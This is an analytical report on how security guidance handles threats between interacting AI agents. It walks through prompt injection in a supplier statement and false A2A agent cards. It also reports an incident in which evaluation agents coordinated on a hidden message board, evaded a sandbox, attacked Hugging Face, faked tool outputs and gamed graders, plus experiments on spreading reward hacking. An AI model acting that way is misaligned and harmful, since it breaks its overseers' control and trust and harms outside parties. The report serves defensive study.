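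*Case Studies*, a playbook based on the guide, describes the expense example as a single agent with retrieval, tools and human review. The example therefore shows how the layers work but shows little about handoffs between agents, which limits its use in a guide to multi-agent systems. The playbook's other cases include ElizaOS, a platform for autonomous agents, and systems that communicate through MCP. It presents all of them as plausible scenarios, not real incidents.

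OWASP does not organise its threat list by MAESTRO, because it worries that a formal method could put off newcomers and because MAESTRO also covers ordinary application threats. A small team could reasonably start with OWASP's six questions and use MAESTRO's layers once its agents exchange work with other systems.

Threat models also go out of date. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes TITO (Threat In and Threat Out), a tool that scans an agent's code and sorts the threats it finds by MAESTRO layer. Developers can run it whenever they change the code, which is a sensible way to keep a threat model current. However, a code scan cannot list the partners of an agent that chooses them while it is running.

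### Following a false agent through A2A

*Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) applied MAESTRO to A2A on 30 April 2025, the month Google launched the protocol. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), who helps lead OWASP's work on agents, describes a threat that shows how an analyst can get from a layer to a control. An attacker registers a false agent using a copy of a real agent's description. Other agents accept it and send it messages, and the attacker reads or changes their instructions.

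Suppose an attacker interferes when a manufacturer's purchasing agent uses A2A to find a shipping company's agent. The attack starts at layer 7, where the purchasing agent reads the card describing the shipping company's agent. Signing the card is the obvious control, but an attacker might try to get around the signature in three ways.

The attacker could copy the shipping company's signed card. The signature would remain valid, but the card would still contain the real company's address, so the messages would go to the right place. Changing the address would invalidate the signature. The attacker could instead write a new card and sign it with a different key. That signature would be mathematically valid, so an agent that checked only for a valid signature would accept the card.

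The purchasing agent therefore needs a list of signers that its company recognises. Tyk's *A2A security* also says an agent should not believe a card unless a recognised signer has signed it. Tyk, which sells software for controlling access to online services, adds that encryption and API keys protect the connection but do not show what the agent at the other end intends. It recommends narrow permissions for access tokens and continuous checks on behaviour.

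At layer 3, ordinary code should check the signature and refuse an unsigned card, because the attacker's description might mislead the model at layer 1. If the purchasing agent accepts the false card anyway, other layers limit the damage. At layer 6, the agent's access token could let it request quotes but not place orders. At layer 2, the agent could send only the weight and destination of the goods, without the customer's name. At layer 5, an alert could tell staff that the agent has contacted a new partner, which Sotiropoulos recommends monitoring.

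None of these controls would help much if the attacker had taken over the real shipping company's agent, because the card, the signature and the address would all be genuine. The manufacturer would have to rely on limiting what it sends and having a person approve large orders.

### From the Top 10 to working code

OWASP released its Top 10 for agentic applications on 9 December 2025. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on it, according to OWASP (2025). Three entries mainly concern interacting agents: insecure communication between agents (ASI07), cascading failures (ASI08) and rogue agents (ASI10).

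Sotiropoulos illustrates a cascading failure with a group of cyber-defence agents. One agent mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. The others accept its alert and begin isolating networks and shutting down services, so the company causes its own outage. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and segmentation to contain such failures. A company could also require a second source of evidence before any shutdown, since the agents in this example all act on one alert.

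Vendors have built software to address the Top 10. Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE* matches the entries to components of a Microsoft toolkit. For ASI07, the AgentMesh component encrypts messages between agents with the protocol that the Signal messaging app uses. Two agents can agree on a first key even when one is offline, which suits agents that start and stop as work arrives. The key then changes with every message, so someone who steals the current key cannot read earlier messages.

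As with mutual TLS, a stored message does not prove which agent wrote it. A company that needs such proof for payments should have agents sign payment messages separately.

The toolkit also gives each agent its own memory area with access controls, and stores policies where agents can read but not change them. Another component compares claims across several models to detect poisoned information. The toolkit's prompt injection filter blocks set phrases, so it has the same weakness as the word filter in the Singapore addendum.

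Microsoft's reference design *Message-Driven Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how agents can exchange messages through a broker, a program that receives messages and passes them on. A client sends a request to an orchestrator, which divides it into subtasks and sends commands to specialised agents. Because the agents do not have to respond immediately, a slow agent need not delay the others.

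The broker is a good place to record messages and to block routes that no agent should use. But a compromised broker could alter a command, so the agents need to sign their own messages.

*Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, by the software developer Velida, includes code for securing communication between agents on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Velida's health-tracking application, Biotrackr, uses one agent, and Velida works out what it would need if it had three: an orchestrator, one that retrieves health records and one that gives advice. The design follows OWASP's guidelines for ASI07 and has settings that other developers could copy.

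| Purpose | Setting |
|---|---|
| Prove identity | Mutual TLS, with the orchestrator accepting only the data agent's specific certificate |
| Limit access | A Microsoft Entra Agent ID token that works only for the data agent |
| Stop replayed messages | Reject messages more than 5 minutes old, and remember each message's one-time number for 10 minutes |
| Limit message size | 1 megabyte for the data agent and half that for the advice agent |
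| Hide patterns in traffic | Pad requests to 8 kilobytes and add a random delay of 50 to 150 milliseconds |

The table is much more useful to an engineer than the advice to "authenticate agents", but the values still depend on the system. If a message waits in a broker for six minutes because the advice agent is busy, the five-minute rule will reject it as a possible replay. A developer who combines the two designs would have to extend the time limit and store the one-time numbers for longer.

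The published code also has a flaw that lets an attacker reuse a captured message. The sender signs the message's content and a summary of the conversation, but not the time, the one-time number or the recipient's name. An attacker could therefore attach the current time and a new number without invalidating the signature. The conversation summary is meant to prevent reuse elsewhere, but the validation code never compares it with the current conversation. Encryption makes messages hard to capture, but Velida includes signatures for cases where an attacker is already inside the network. Signing all the fields together, and checking the recipient and the conversation on arrival, would fix the flaw.

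Velida lists other omissions. The design does not replace certificates automatically or scan messages for hidden instructions. If the store of one-time numbers fails, the system cannot detect replays until someone restores the store.

### Overlapping lists and untested controls

Developers may find advice on the same problem under several names. Besides the threat list and the Top 10, OWASP has a project on scoring the severity of AI vulnerabilities, with its own list of ten agent risks. The table matches the closest entries across the three lists.

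| Problem | Threat list | Top 10 | Severity project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged or altered messages | T12, agent communication poisoning, and T16, protocol abuse | ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication | Agent identity impersonation |
| Errors that spread | T5, cascading hallucination attacks | ASI08, cascading failures | Agent cascading failures |
| A compromised agent | T13, rogue agents | ASI10, rogue agents | Agent orchestration and multi-agent exploitation |

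The lists also classify the same event differently. In 2025, a coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database and hid what it had done. OWASP's threat list uses this as an example of a supply-chain attack, while *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) uses it to illustrate rogue agents. The second label fits better because no outsider had tampered with the agent's components. A team that filed the incident under supply chain might check software signatures instead of separating its test and production databases.

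OWASP revises its documents quickly but not all at once. It updated the threat list in December 2025, ten months after the first version. The multi-agent guide is version 1.0 from April 2025, so it predates the list's entry on protocol abuse. Speed also leads to mistakes, as in the slides by Sotiropoulos, where the explanation of how cascading failures occur repeats the one for memory poisoning almost word for word.

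The evidence is scarcest for risks from interacting agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks" and name an incident for six of them. They name none for insecure communication between agents or for cascading failures, and the Replit case involved a single agent. These two risks may still belong on the list, since a list limited to past disasters would be of little use, but the named incidents do not show that companies have already suffered all ten.

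There is even less evidence that the controls work. OWASP (2025) offers FinBot, a deliberately vulnerable application on which people can practise attacking and defending agents. It is designed to test their skills, but could in principle also be used to compare controls. The playbooks do not report how often agreement among agents stops an attack, or how many false alarms their monitoring produces. Sotiropoulos and colleagues have announced a partnership with LASR, a British AI security laboratory, to turn research into working safeguards. This work may eventually provide such figures.

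Vendors have a further reason to present their controls favourably. Microsoft's page matches each risk to a part of its own toolkit, and PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* restates the entry on communication before directing readers to the company's product. Tyk, whose software sits between services, recommends controls that its software can enforce. The advice may be sound in each case, but no vendor has much reason to recommend using fewer agents. Velida points out that a system with only one agent has no messages between agents to attack, so the simplest control for many small applications is to use a single agent.

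Agreement between industry and government documents also provides little independent confirmation, because some of the same people worked on both. NIST's Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the paper on NIST's planned overlays, sat on the review board for OWASP's agent work. OWASP also lists him and someone from the US agency CISA as contributors to the severity project. Sotiropoulos names NIST and the UK's NCSC among the organisations consulted on the Top 10, and he wrote the guide to the UK's AI security code that later became part of an ETSI standard. This exchange probably improves all the documents, but it could also spread errors between them.

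### Why practitioners often get there first

Practitioners have a good defence against most of these criticisms. They meet the problems first because they build and repair the systems. Huang and Habler analysed A2A within weeks of its launch, and Singapore's draft addendum followed about six months later. If OWASP had waited for measured results on every control, developers would have had no shared list of threats while choosing their first designs.

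Practitioners can also be more specific than government agencies, which have to write for companies that use many different products. An agency can recommend short-lived credentials but can hardly specify an Azure token. A developer on Azure can copy Velida's settings in an afternoon. The code is public, so others can find mistakes in it more easily than in a phrase such as "strict boundaries".

OWASP proposed an Agent Naming Service, which helps agents find and identify each other, and the internet company GoDaddy has put it into production, according to Sotiropoulos and colleagues. Live use can show whether agents find the right partners and what happens when an entry is out of date, but other companies can learn from it only if GoDaddy publishes what went wrong.

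## One attack scenario compared across the documents

A furniture maker buys foam from a regular supplier and uses three AI agents to handle the bills. An intake agent reads suppliers' documents, a checking agent compares them with orders and deliveries, and a payment agent can pay up to $50,000. An attacker breaks into the supplier's email account and sends the furniture maker a statement for $48,000, which it does owe. Hidden text in the statement gives a new bank account, claims the accounts department has confirmed it by telephone, and demands payment today.

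A control could stop the harm at four points:

1. Reading: the intake agent reads the statement and repeats the hidden text in its summary.
2. Handoff: the checking agent receives the summary, finds that the amount matches the deliveries, and accepts the new account.
3. Payment request: the checking agent asks the payment agent to pay. The payment agent sees that the account is new and asks for confirmation.
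4. Supplier's agent: the checking agent contacts the supplier's own agent through A2A. That agent searches the supplier's mailbox, where the attacker has left a message about the new account, and confirms the change. The payment agent then sends the money.

Every agent in this scenario is genuine, and every message arrives as its sender wrote it. The table shows what the furniture maker would do at each point under each set of guidance. Some entries apply general advice to this case.

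| Guidance | Reading | Handoff | Payment request | Supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore addendum | Treat the statement and everything it influences as tainted | Authenticate the sender and separate data from control flow | Check permission on every request | Authenticate it and treat its answers as tainted |
| IMDA framework | Limit the intake agent's tools and access | Use structured messages | Cap payments and require human approval | Confine it to the supplier's platform, as MSD does |
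| Five Eyes guidance | Filter for injected instructions and set a clear order of priority | Use mutual TLS and "strict boundaries" | Leave the payment to a person | Refuse it unless it is in a trusted registry |
| Australian report | Consult the Five Eyes guidance | Use set fields and record the source of each claim | Check authority just before paying | Agree shared rules or restrict what its messages can trigger |
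| BSI and ANSSI paper | Sandbox the agent and restrict its output | Do not trust the summary blindly | Have a person supervise the decision | Check its messages on arrival |
| NIST's existing controls | Validate the document (SI-10) | Validate the summary too | Limit the payment agent's access (AC-6) | No multi-agent overlay yet |
| OWASP | Test the agent with attacks | Authenticate the message and check its format | Require several agents to agree | Watch for rogue behaviour |
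| Vendors | Block set phrases (Microsoft) | Sign and encrypt the message (Velida) | Accept only tokens meant for this agent (Velida) | Accept its card only from a recognised signer (Tyk) |

China's advice on OpenClaw would add a separate machine or container for each agent. That would not stop this attack, because the false account number travels through channels that the company permits.

The documents also assign the work to different parties. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gives it to the system owner, while IMDA wants a named person to be accountable for the whole application. The Five Eyes agencies address most of their advice on reading and handoffs to developers. If the furniture maker bought its agents and followed the Five Eyes advice, it would therefore start by questioning the vendor. A system owner using the Singapore addendum would start by mapping the system. Reid and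 colleagues tried to identify who can act on each risk. In this scenario, the furniture maker can act alone until the supplier's agent joins.

### Whether to have a payment agent at all

The Five Eyes agencies would prevent the scenario by ruling out the payment agent. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which excludes sending $48,000 to a new account. The furniture maker could keep the other two agents and have a clerk make the payments. The agencies also want safeguards that stop a system approved for low-risk tasks from moving into riskier ones on its own. The checking agent should therefore have no route to the bank, even through another agent.

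The Singapore addendum allows a different design, which keeps the payment agent and has software check its permissions on every request. NIST also treats payment as something to secure, since its example of a multi-agent system reimburses expenses.

Permission checks alone would not stop this fraud, because the checking agent is allowed to request payments and the payment agent is allowed to make them. A clerk could stop it, but only by looking beyond the summary, which contains the attacker's claims. Reviewing 40 bills a day at three minutes each would take the clerk two hours.

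A cheaper design would let the payment agent pay only accounts already on file and refer any request to pay a new account to the clerk. This breaks the Five Eyes rule on low-risk tasks, but it removes the one ability the attacker needs. It also fits IMDA's preference for limits that software enforces. For a company with many routine payments, this is probably the best of these designs, provided no agent can edit the accounts on file.

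### Reading the statement

The Five Eyes agencies write that agents should consider how trustworthy a data source is when making decisions. They also recommend a clear order of priority among instructions, so that the company's rules outrank text in a statement. This may make an injection less likely to work, but it still relies on the model to distinguish the company's rules from the statement's text.

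The Singapore addendum advises separating data from control flow. This leads to a stricter design in which the intake agent could return only predefined fields, as in the bank's onboarding system. That would keep out the story about the telephone call but not the false account number, so the company would still have to compare the number with the one on file.

Neither document lists fields for the company to copy. The Australian report adds little here because Reid and colleagues treat single-agent failures as background.

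### Passing the summary on

The most specific advice on handoffs protects against outsiders, but in this scenario the intake agent itself sends the false summary, once and on time. A developer could, for example, copy Velida's five-minute limit on messages and use the mutual TLS that the Five Eyes agencies recommend. These measures would stop an outsider from forging the summary or sending it twice.

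The NSA's advice on MCP, to treat every output as untrusted input to the next step, is more useful. BSI and ANSSI's warning against blind trust in a model's outputs leads to the same design. In that design, the checking agent would use the amount in the summary to look up the deliveries, but it would take the bank account from the company's own supplier records.

OWASP recommends rules for valid messages, and Reid and colleagues, like IMDA, recommend structured messages. These measures would stop the fraud only if an engineer also wrote a rule on which facts an agent may accept from a message.

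### Asking for the payment

The Singapore addendum's permission check and delegation limits have little effect on the payment request, for the same reasons as in the bank's onboarding system.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend issuing credentials for privileged actions only when an agent needs them. The payment agent would then need a new credential to pay the $48,000. But this would block the payment only if the request failed a check by the service that issues credentials, and in this case the debt is real and the amount is below the limit.

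A signed record of what the company originally agreed to could supply that reason. *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* (Huang and Huang, 2025) describes an extension to A2A and MCP that records a user's authorisation in cryptographically signed "mandates". If this were adapted to our case, the purchasing manager would sign a mandate when ordering the foam. It would name the supplier, its bank account and a maximum payment of $48,000. Ordinary software would compare the payment request with the mandate, find a different account, and refuse to pay.

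This works because the manager signed before the attacker's statement arrived. It would fail if the mandate left out the account number, or if the manager signed a new one after reading the false summary. AP2 is for e-commerce, so a company that pays suppliers by invoice would have to fit mandates into its purchasing process.

The Five Eyes agencies make a similar but more general recommendation to use cryptographic integrity checks on agents' constraints. The furniture maker could sign the rule "pay only into accounts on file" so that no agent could change it unnoticed. OWASP's recommendation that several agents agree before a critical decision is weaker here, since agents that read the same summary would probably agree to pay.

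### When the supplier's agent joins

The guidance leads to very different designs for handling the supplier's agent. If the furniture maker followed MSD's example in the IMDA framework, the two companies' agents would not communicate by default. Under the Five Eyes guidance, the supplier's agent would first have to be listed in a trusted registry. A company using the Singapore addendum could accept the agent after authenticating it, but should treat its answers as tainted.

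Registration and authentication would succeed in this case because the agent really belongs to the supplier. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (Habler, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on managing agent cards, protecting task integrity and authenticating agents. Those are sensible priorities for preventing impersonation, but here the supplier's own agent has been deceived.

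The confirmation makes the fraud more convincing. The Five Eyes agencies recommend confirming critical parts of an output against multiple sources. The checking agent appears to do this because the supplier's agent agrees with the statement, but both the statement and the confirmation come from the mailbox that the attacker controls. A clerk should instead telephone the supplier on a number from the original contract, because the attacker probably does not control that source.

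The agencies also list sending data out of the network among the actions that may need human approval. Read literally, this would require a person to approve the checking agent's question to the supplier's agent. That person might notice the change of account, but approving every message would make most exchanges between companies too slow to be practical. The furniture maker could reasonably require approval only for messages about bank details, prices and contracts.

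Reid and colleagues give the most useful guidance on who can act. If its contract to buy foam contains no rules for agents, the furniture maker should follow their stricter advice for open environments. The furniture maker cannot inspect the supplier's agent or make the supplier test it, but it can prevent the agent's answers from changing a bank account.

Their analysis excludes failures in which a person breaks rules that the parties have agreed on. It applies here because the supplier is a victim. If the supplier had agreed to shared rules and then planted the hidden text itself, the analysis would not cover that fraud.

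### The five questions

The next table gives an answer and a reason for each of the five questions from the start of the comparison. "Partly" means a company could use the advice but would have to fill in an important part itself.

| Guidance | Names threats between agents? | Gives controls for them? | Detailed enough to implement? | Explains testing? | Covers other organisations' agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
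| Singapore addendum | Yes: includes a table of A2A threats | Yes: limits delegation and interactions | Partly: permitted transfers are clear, but limits have no figures | Partly: the workflow map shows which paths to test | Partly: covers A2A, but the owner cannot trace a partner's data |
| IMDA framework | Yes: names conflict, collusion and others | Partly: has no specific control for collusion | Partly: leaves open how sub-agents get permissions | Yes: recommends joint tests with a compromised agent | Partly: MSD's example confines suppliers' agents |
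| Five Eyes guidance | Yes: describes rogue agents and altered messages | Yes: covers authentication, delegation and agreement | Partly: specifies mutual TLS but not what a recipient checks | Partly: recommends joint attacks and STPA without a worked example | Partly: treats outside agents as third-party components |
| Australian report | Yes: this is its whole subject | Yes: offers several for each failure | Partly: leaves the choice and settings to the organisation | Yes: recommends stages from simulation to live use | Yes: covers partners and strangers |
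| NIST's planned overlay | Not yet: has only a scenario | Not yet: has no draft | Not yet: full specification is the aim | Not yet: procedures exist only for current controls | Not yet: the example has one operator |
| BSI and ANSSI paper | Partly: covers injection and poisoning, which can spread | Partly: its principles apply at each connection | No: prescribes no specific technology | Partly: monitoring can reveal failures in use | Partly: a company can check incoming messages |
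| OWASP and Cloud Security Alliance | Yes: cover poisoned messages and rogue agents | Yes: OWASP groups them in playbooks | Partly: trust scores have no formula | Partly: OWASP offers an application for practice | Partly: A2A analysis covers false partners |
| Vendors | Yes: Microsoft and Velida use OWASP's entry on communication | Yes: provide signing, encryption and message routing | Yes: Velida includes code, though it has a flaw | Partly: developers can test the published code | Partly: Tyk covers the signatures on agents' cards |

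The Australian report covers outside agents best and the vendors give the most detail, but neither would be enough for the furniture maker. It could use the Singapore addendum to trace the path from the statement to the payment, the NSA's advice to set the rule for handoffs, and IMDA's guidance to assign responsibility and plan joint tests. It should first consider the Five Eyes agencies' question of whether it needs a payment agent.

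### How many recommendations concern several agents

The Five Eyes guidance lists 108 recommendations as separate bullet points in its four sections on designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Ten of them, or about 9%, count as multi-agent under a strict rule that a recommendation must explicitly concern a relation between agents, such as a message, a handoff, a delegation, a check by one agent on another, or a test with other agents present.

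| Stage | All recommendations | Multi-agent recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Development | 34 | 6 | 18% |
| Deployment | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Operation | 37 | 1 | 3% |
| Total | 108 | 10 | 9% |

A looser rule would also count comparing the registry with the agents running, placing high-risk agents in separate domains, and giving agents trust scores. That would bring the total to 13, or 12%. Neither count includes 14 recommendations on preparing for future risks and 18 general prerequisites in the appendix.

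Companies that buy their agents get the least multi-agent advice. Only two of the 60 recommendations on deployment and operation meet the strict rule. One is to have a second agent check new tasks against policy, and the other is to have redundant agents check each other's outputs. The furniture maker would find the advice on handoffs, delegation and unified logs only in the sections for developers.

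Even when a document has a low share of guidance specific to multi-agent systems, the rest can still be relevant. Human approval of high-impact actions, for example, would apply to a single agent too, and it could stop this fraud.

The same count would be less informative for the other documents. Control 3.4 in the Singapore addendum covers authentication, segmentation, consensus and logging, so the count would depend on whether it was treated as one recommendation or four. In the Australian report, nearly every control would qualify because the report is about interactions between agents. NIST has no multi-agent overlay to count.

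### Shared sources and commercial interests

Huang and Habler's article applies Huang's MAESTRO method to A2A, and the Singapore addendum adapts its table of A2A threats from that article. Habler and colleagues, including Huang, used the same method on A2A in a separate paper. A developer who found similar threats in all three documents might wrongly think that three independent teams had identified them.

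The addendum also reproduces OWASP's threat list. The Five Eyes agencies recommend OWASP's work for threat modelling. Their reading list includes OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications and the guide by OWASP's Sotiropoulos to the UK's AI security code. IMDA drew on the Gradient Institute's 2025 report.

Borrowing lets companies use the same names for threats and saves a small agency from having to rediscover every attack. But if the original analysis misses something, the copy probably will too, and comparing them will not reveal the gap. Copies can also go out of date. OWASP updated its list while Singapore's consultation on the draft addendum was still open.

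The Singapore addendum, the NSA's advice on MCP and Microsoft's toolkit all include filters for suspicious words or phrases. Their inclusion in three documents is not evidence that the filters work, and an attacker could get the false account number past all of them.

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents prove they are running unmodified code, but the addendum repeats OWASP's point that cryptographic attestation for language models does not exist yet. A company that read only the Five Eyes guidance might wrongly expect attestation to cover the model's behaviour as well.

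The Five Eyes agencies also write that existing frameworks, such as OWASP's list for language-model applications, focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. That criticism is partly out of date, because the agencies' own reading list includes OWASP's newer list for agents.

Many of the contributors have commercial interests. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore developed the addendum with industry, government and international partners. The named contributors include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell security products, and AmChamSG, which represents businesses. Palo Alto Networks also worked with OWASP on agent security and calls the collaboration "pioneering". Huang runs the company DistributedApps.ai, and Habler works at the accounting software company Intuit.

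Contributors with these ties can still give good advice, since someone who secures accounting software may understand a false invoice better than a government official does. The more likely problem is that they leave out measures few companies profit from recommending, such as a phone call to a number on file. The Five Eyes agencies, which have no product to sell, give the clearest advice against using a payment agent.

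The furniture maker can check a vendor's claims without settling who borrowed from whom. It could put a false account number in a test statement, have a simulated supplier's agent confirm the number, and see whether the system tries to pay. It should then repeat the test with the vendor's product switched off to see whether the product or another control stopped the payment.

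## Incidents and experiments that test the recommendations

The furniture maker's test would cover one system and one attack. A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and a series of controlled experiments published that November involved much larger groups of agents. Other researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistake, which matters for any rule that requires several agents to agree.

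### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a difficult cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, most of which were supposed to work alone. Some of them discovered that they could leave notes for each other in a shared internal service meant only for installing software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

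No person told the agents to attack. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the grading software, and they expected Hugging Face's data to contain clues about how that software worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

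The agents also influenced each other. METR, which evaluates AI models, looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that over 90% joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because its user had not authorised action against an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part.

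### Controls that assume declared channels

Most of the recommended controls on messages between agents work only on channels that the designers know about. Mutual TLS protects a connection that someone has set up. Interaction caps and unified logs cover only the messages that the system can detect. Structured messages and delegation limits need software at a known point to enforce them. None of these controls would have covered a message board that OpenAI did not know its agents could create.

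The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that rogue agents may use hidden channels. But a trusted registry would not have exposed this channel, because OpenAI itself had launched every agent on the board.

On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some of the agents added their own authentication by signing their messages cryptographically. METR counted at least 19 signing agents and 429 signed messages. The attack was almost over by then, so the signatures did little to help it. But they show that agents can prove their identities to each other while coordinating unauthorised work.

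Controls on the agents' surroundings would have helped more. If OpenAI had given each agent a separate copy of the shared service, or made the shared service read-only for them, the agents would have had no common place to leave notes. Segmentation and least privilege both lead to that design. The NCSC's stricter levels of network restriction would also have made outside systems harder to reach. Isolation can still fail, however. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got around it through previously unknown weaknesses.

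Monitoring might have helped where isolation failed. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on this evaluation. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the investigation.

The incident also supports the Five Eyes advice to keep agents from writing to logs and to compare several independent records. METR found false tool outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases METR saw were small tests, but an investigator who relied on one record could have missed a larger deception.

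Someone also has to act on a warning. An OpenAI team noticed message board activity in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage on 5 July did not know what that activity meant. They rebuilt the affected service, which erased an earlier message board, but agents had a new one running by 8 July. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The NCSC advises deciding in advance who can stop an agent, and OpenAI's rule adds a time limit for doing so.

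An ordinary company is unlikely to see a swarm of this kind, because the agents had unusually large budgets and reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In a summary with the same title as METR's report, Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, estimates that the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI found that its normal production settings could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

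Many companies have agents that can write to the same folder, calendar or code repository. A company following the Singapore addendum could add every such place to its workflow map, including those that agents aren't supposed to use for messages.

METR's figures are estimates. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had AI agents do much of the analysis, which METR says was often unreliable. METR and OpenAI agreed to exclude the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation. The investigation therefore shows how the agents under investigation behaved, but the conclusions about which controls would have helped are inferences.

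### Cheating that spreads through genuine messages

A controlled experiment can isolate how one agent's work affects another agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions registered in advance, using six commercial models and 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and required an agent that could not complete the task to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

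In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Software automatically labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest work. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat and changed one feature of the record at a time. These results are for one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and come from several different experiments:

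| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

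Authentication would not have stopped this spread, because the code in the record came from the teammate named there and nobody altered it on the way. The checking software had also really issued the "accepted" label. Signing the record would have protected the cheat and its label from tampering, and might have made both look more trustworthy.

A filter for injected instructions would not have caught the cheat, because it was working code and contained no command to copy it. Every agent's instructions already included a rule against cheating, so a clear order of priority was not enough. Telling agents that the record was for information only also helped little, reducing cheating from 86% to 80% for gpt-4.1. The NSA's advice to treat every output as untrusted therefore needs software to enforce it, since an agent may read the warning and copy the work anyway.

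Something similar could happen at the furniture maker. Suppose the payment system accepts a new bank account only if the checking agent has filled in the "confirmed by telephone" field. One agent fills it in without a call, the payment goes through, and other agents see the approved record and may start doing the same. Each message would have a valid signature and the correct format. The company could prevent this by having the payment system check the telephone log for the call.

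For code, Vaid recommends a comparable fix: labeling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. The experiments did not try this, but they did test an AI reviewer, which read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Reviewing content is therefore worthwhile, but the system should probably also keep rejected work away from other agents. This is consistent with OWASP's advice to isolate a rogue agent's messages and memory. Vaid lists removing rejected cheats as a question for future research.

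Warnings worked much better when they came before the cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted. In an earlier experiment, an honest agent left a note above its own code in the record, explaining why it had aborted the task. The note had little effect, with 78 of 84 agents still copying the accepted cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the note. A company that wants its agents to report problems should therefore give them a channel that others read before any approval takes effect.

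In some respects, the findings apply to companies better than those from Hugging Face do. Vaid used released models with ordinary instructions, and the shared record resembles a ticket queue or code repository. But every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and at least 80% of the agents ran on one model. Companies will have fewer impossible tasks, so the percentages don't predict the rates they will see.

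Some results also suggest limits to the spread. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again when they moved to a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore be a simple precaution.

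The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company should therefore test the model it plans to use on its own kind of work.

These results strongly support IMDA's recommendation to test agents together as well as individually. A company that tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen a cheating rate of 7%, but the rate could have risen to 94% once the company connected its agents.

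### Whether agreement between agents catches errors

The Singapore addendum, the Five Eyes guidance and OWASP all recommend requiring several agents to agree before certain actions. This gives more protection when the agents make different mistakes.

Suppose three agents check a payment and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. A majority is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases. If the agents always err together, a majority is wrong in 10% of cases, so the company pays for three checks that are no more accurate than one.

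In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. That rate depends on each model's error rate and on the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if two equally accurate models always err together. Real models fall between these extremes. If each model errs 10% of the time, the rate at which both err is 0.01 + 0.09 × the correlation.

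Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies those figures to the payment check. The last column assumes that all three agents give the same verdict in a share of cases equal to the correlation and err independently in the rest.

| Correlation between errors | Two checkers both wrong | Majority of three wrong |
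|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| 1 (always together) | 10.0% | 10.0% |

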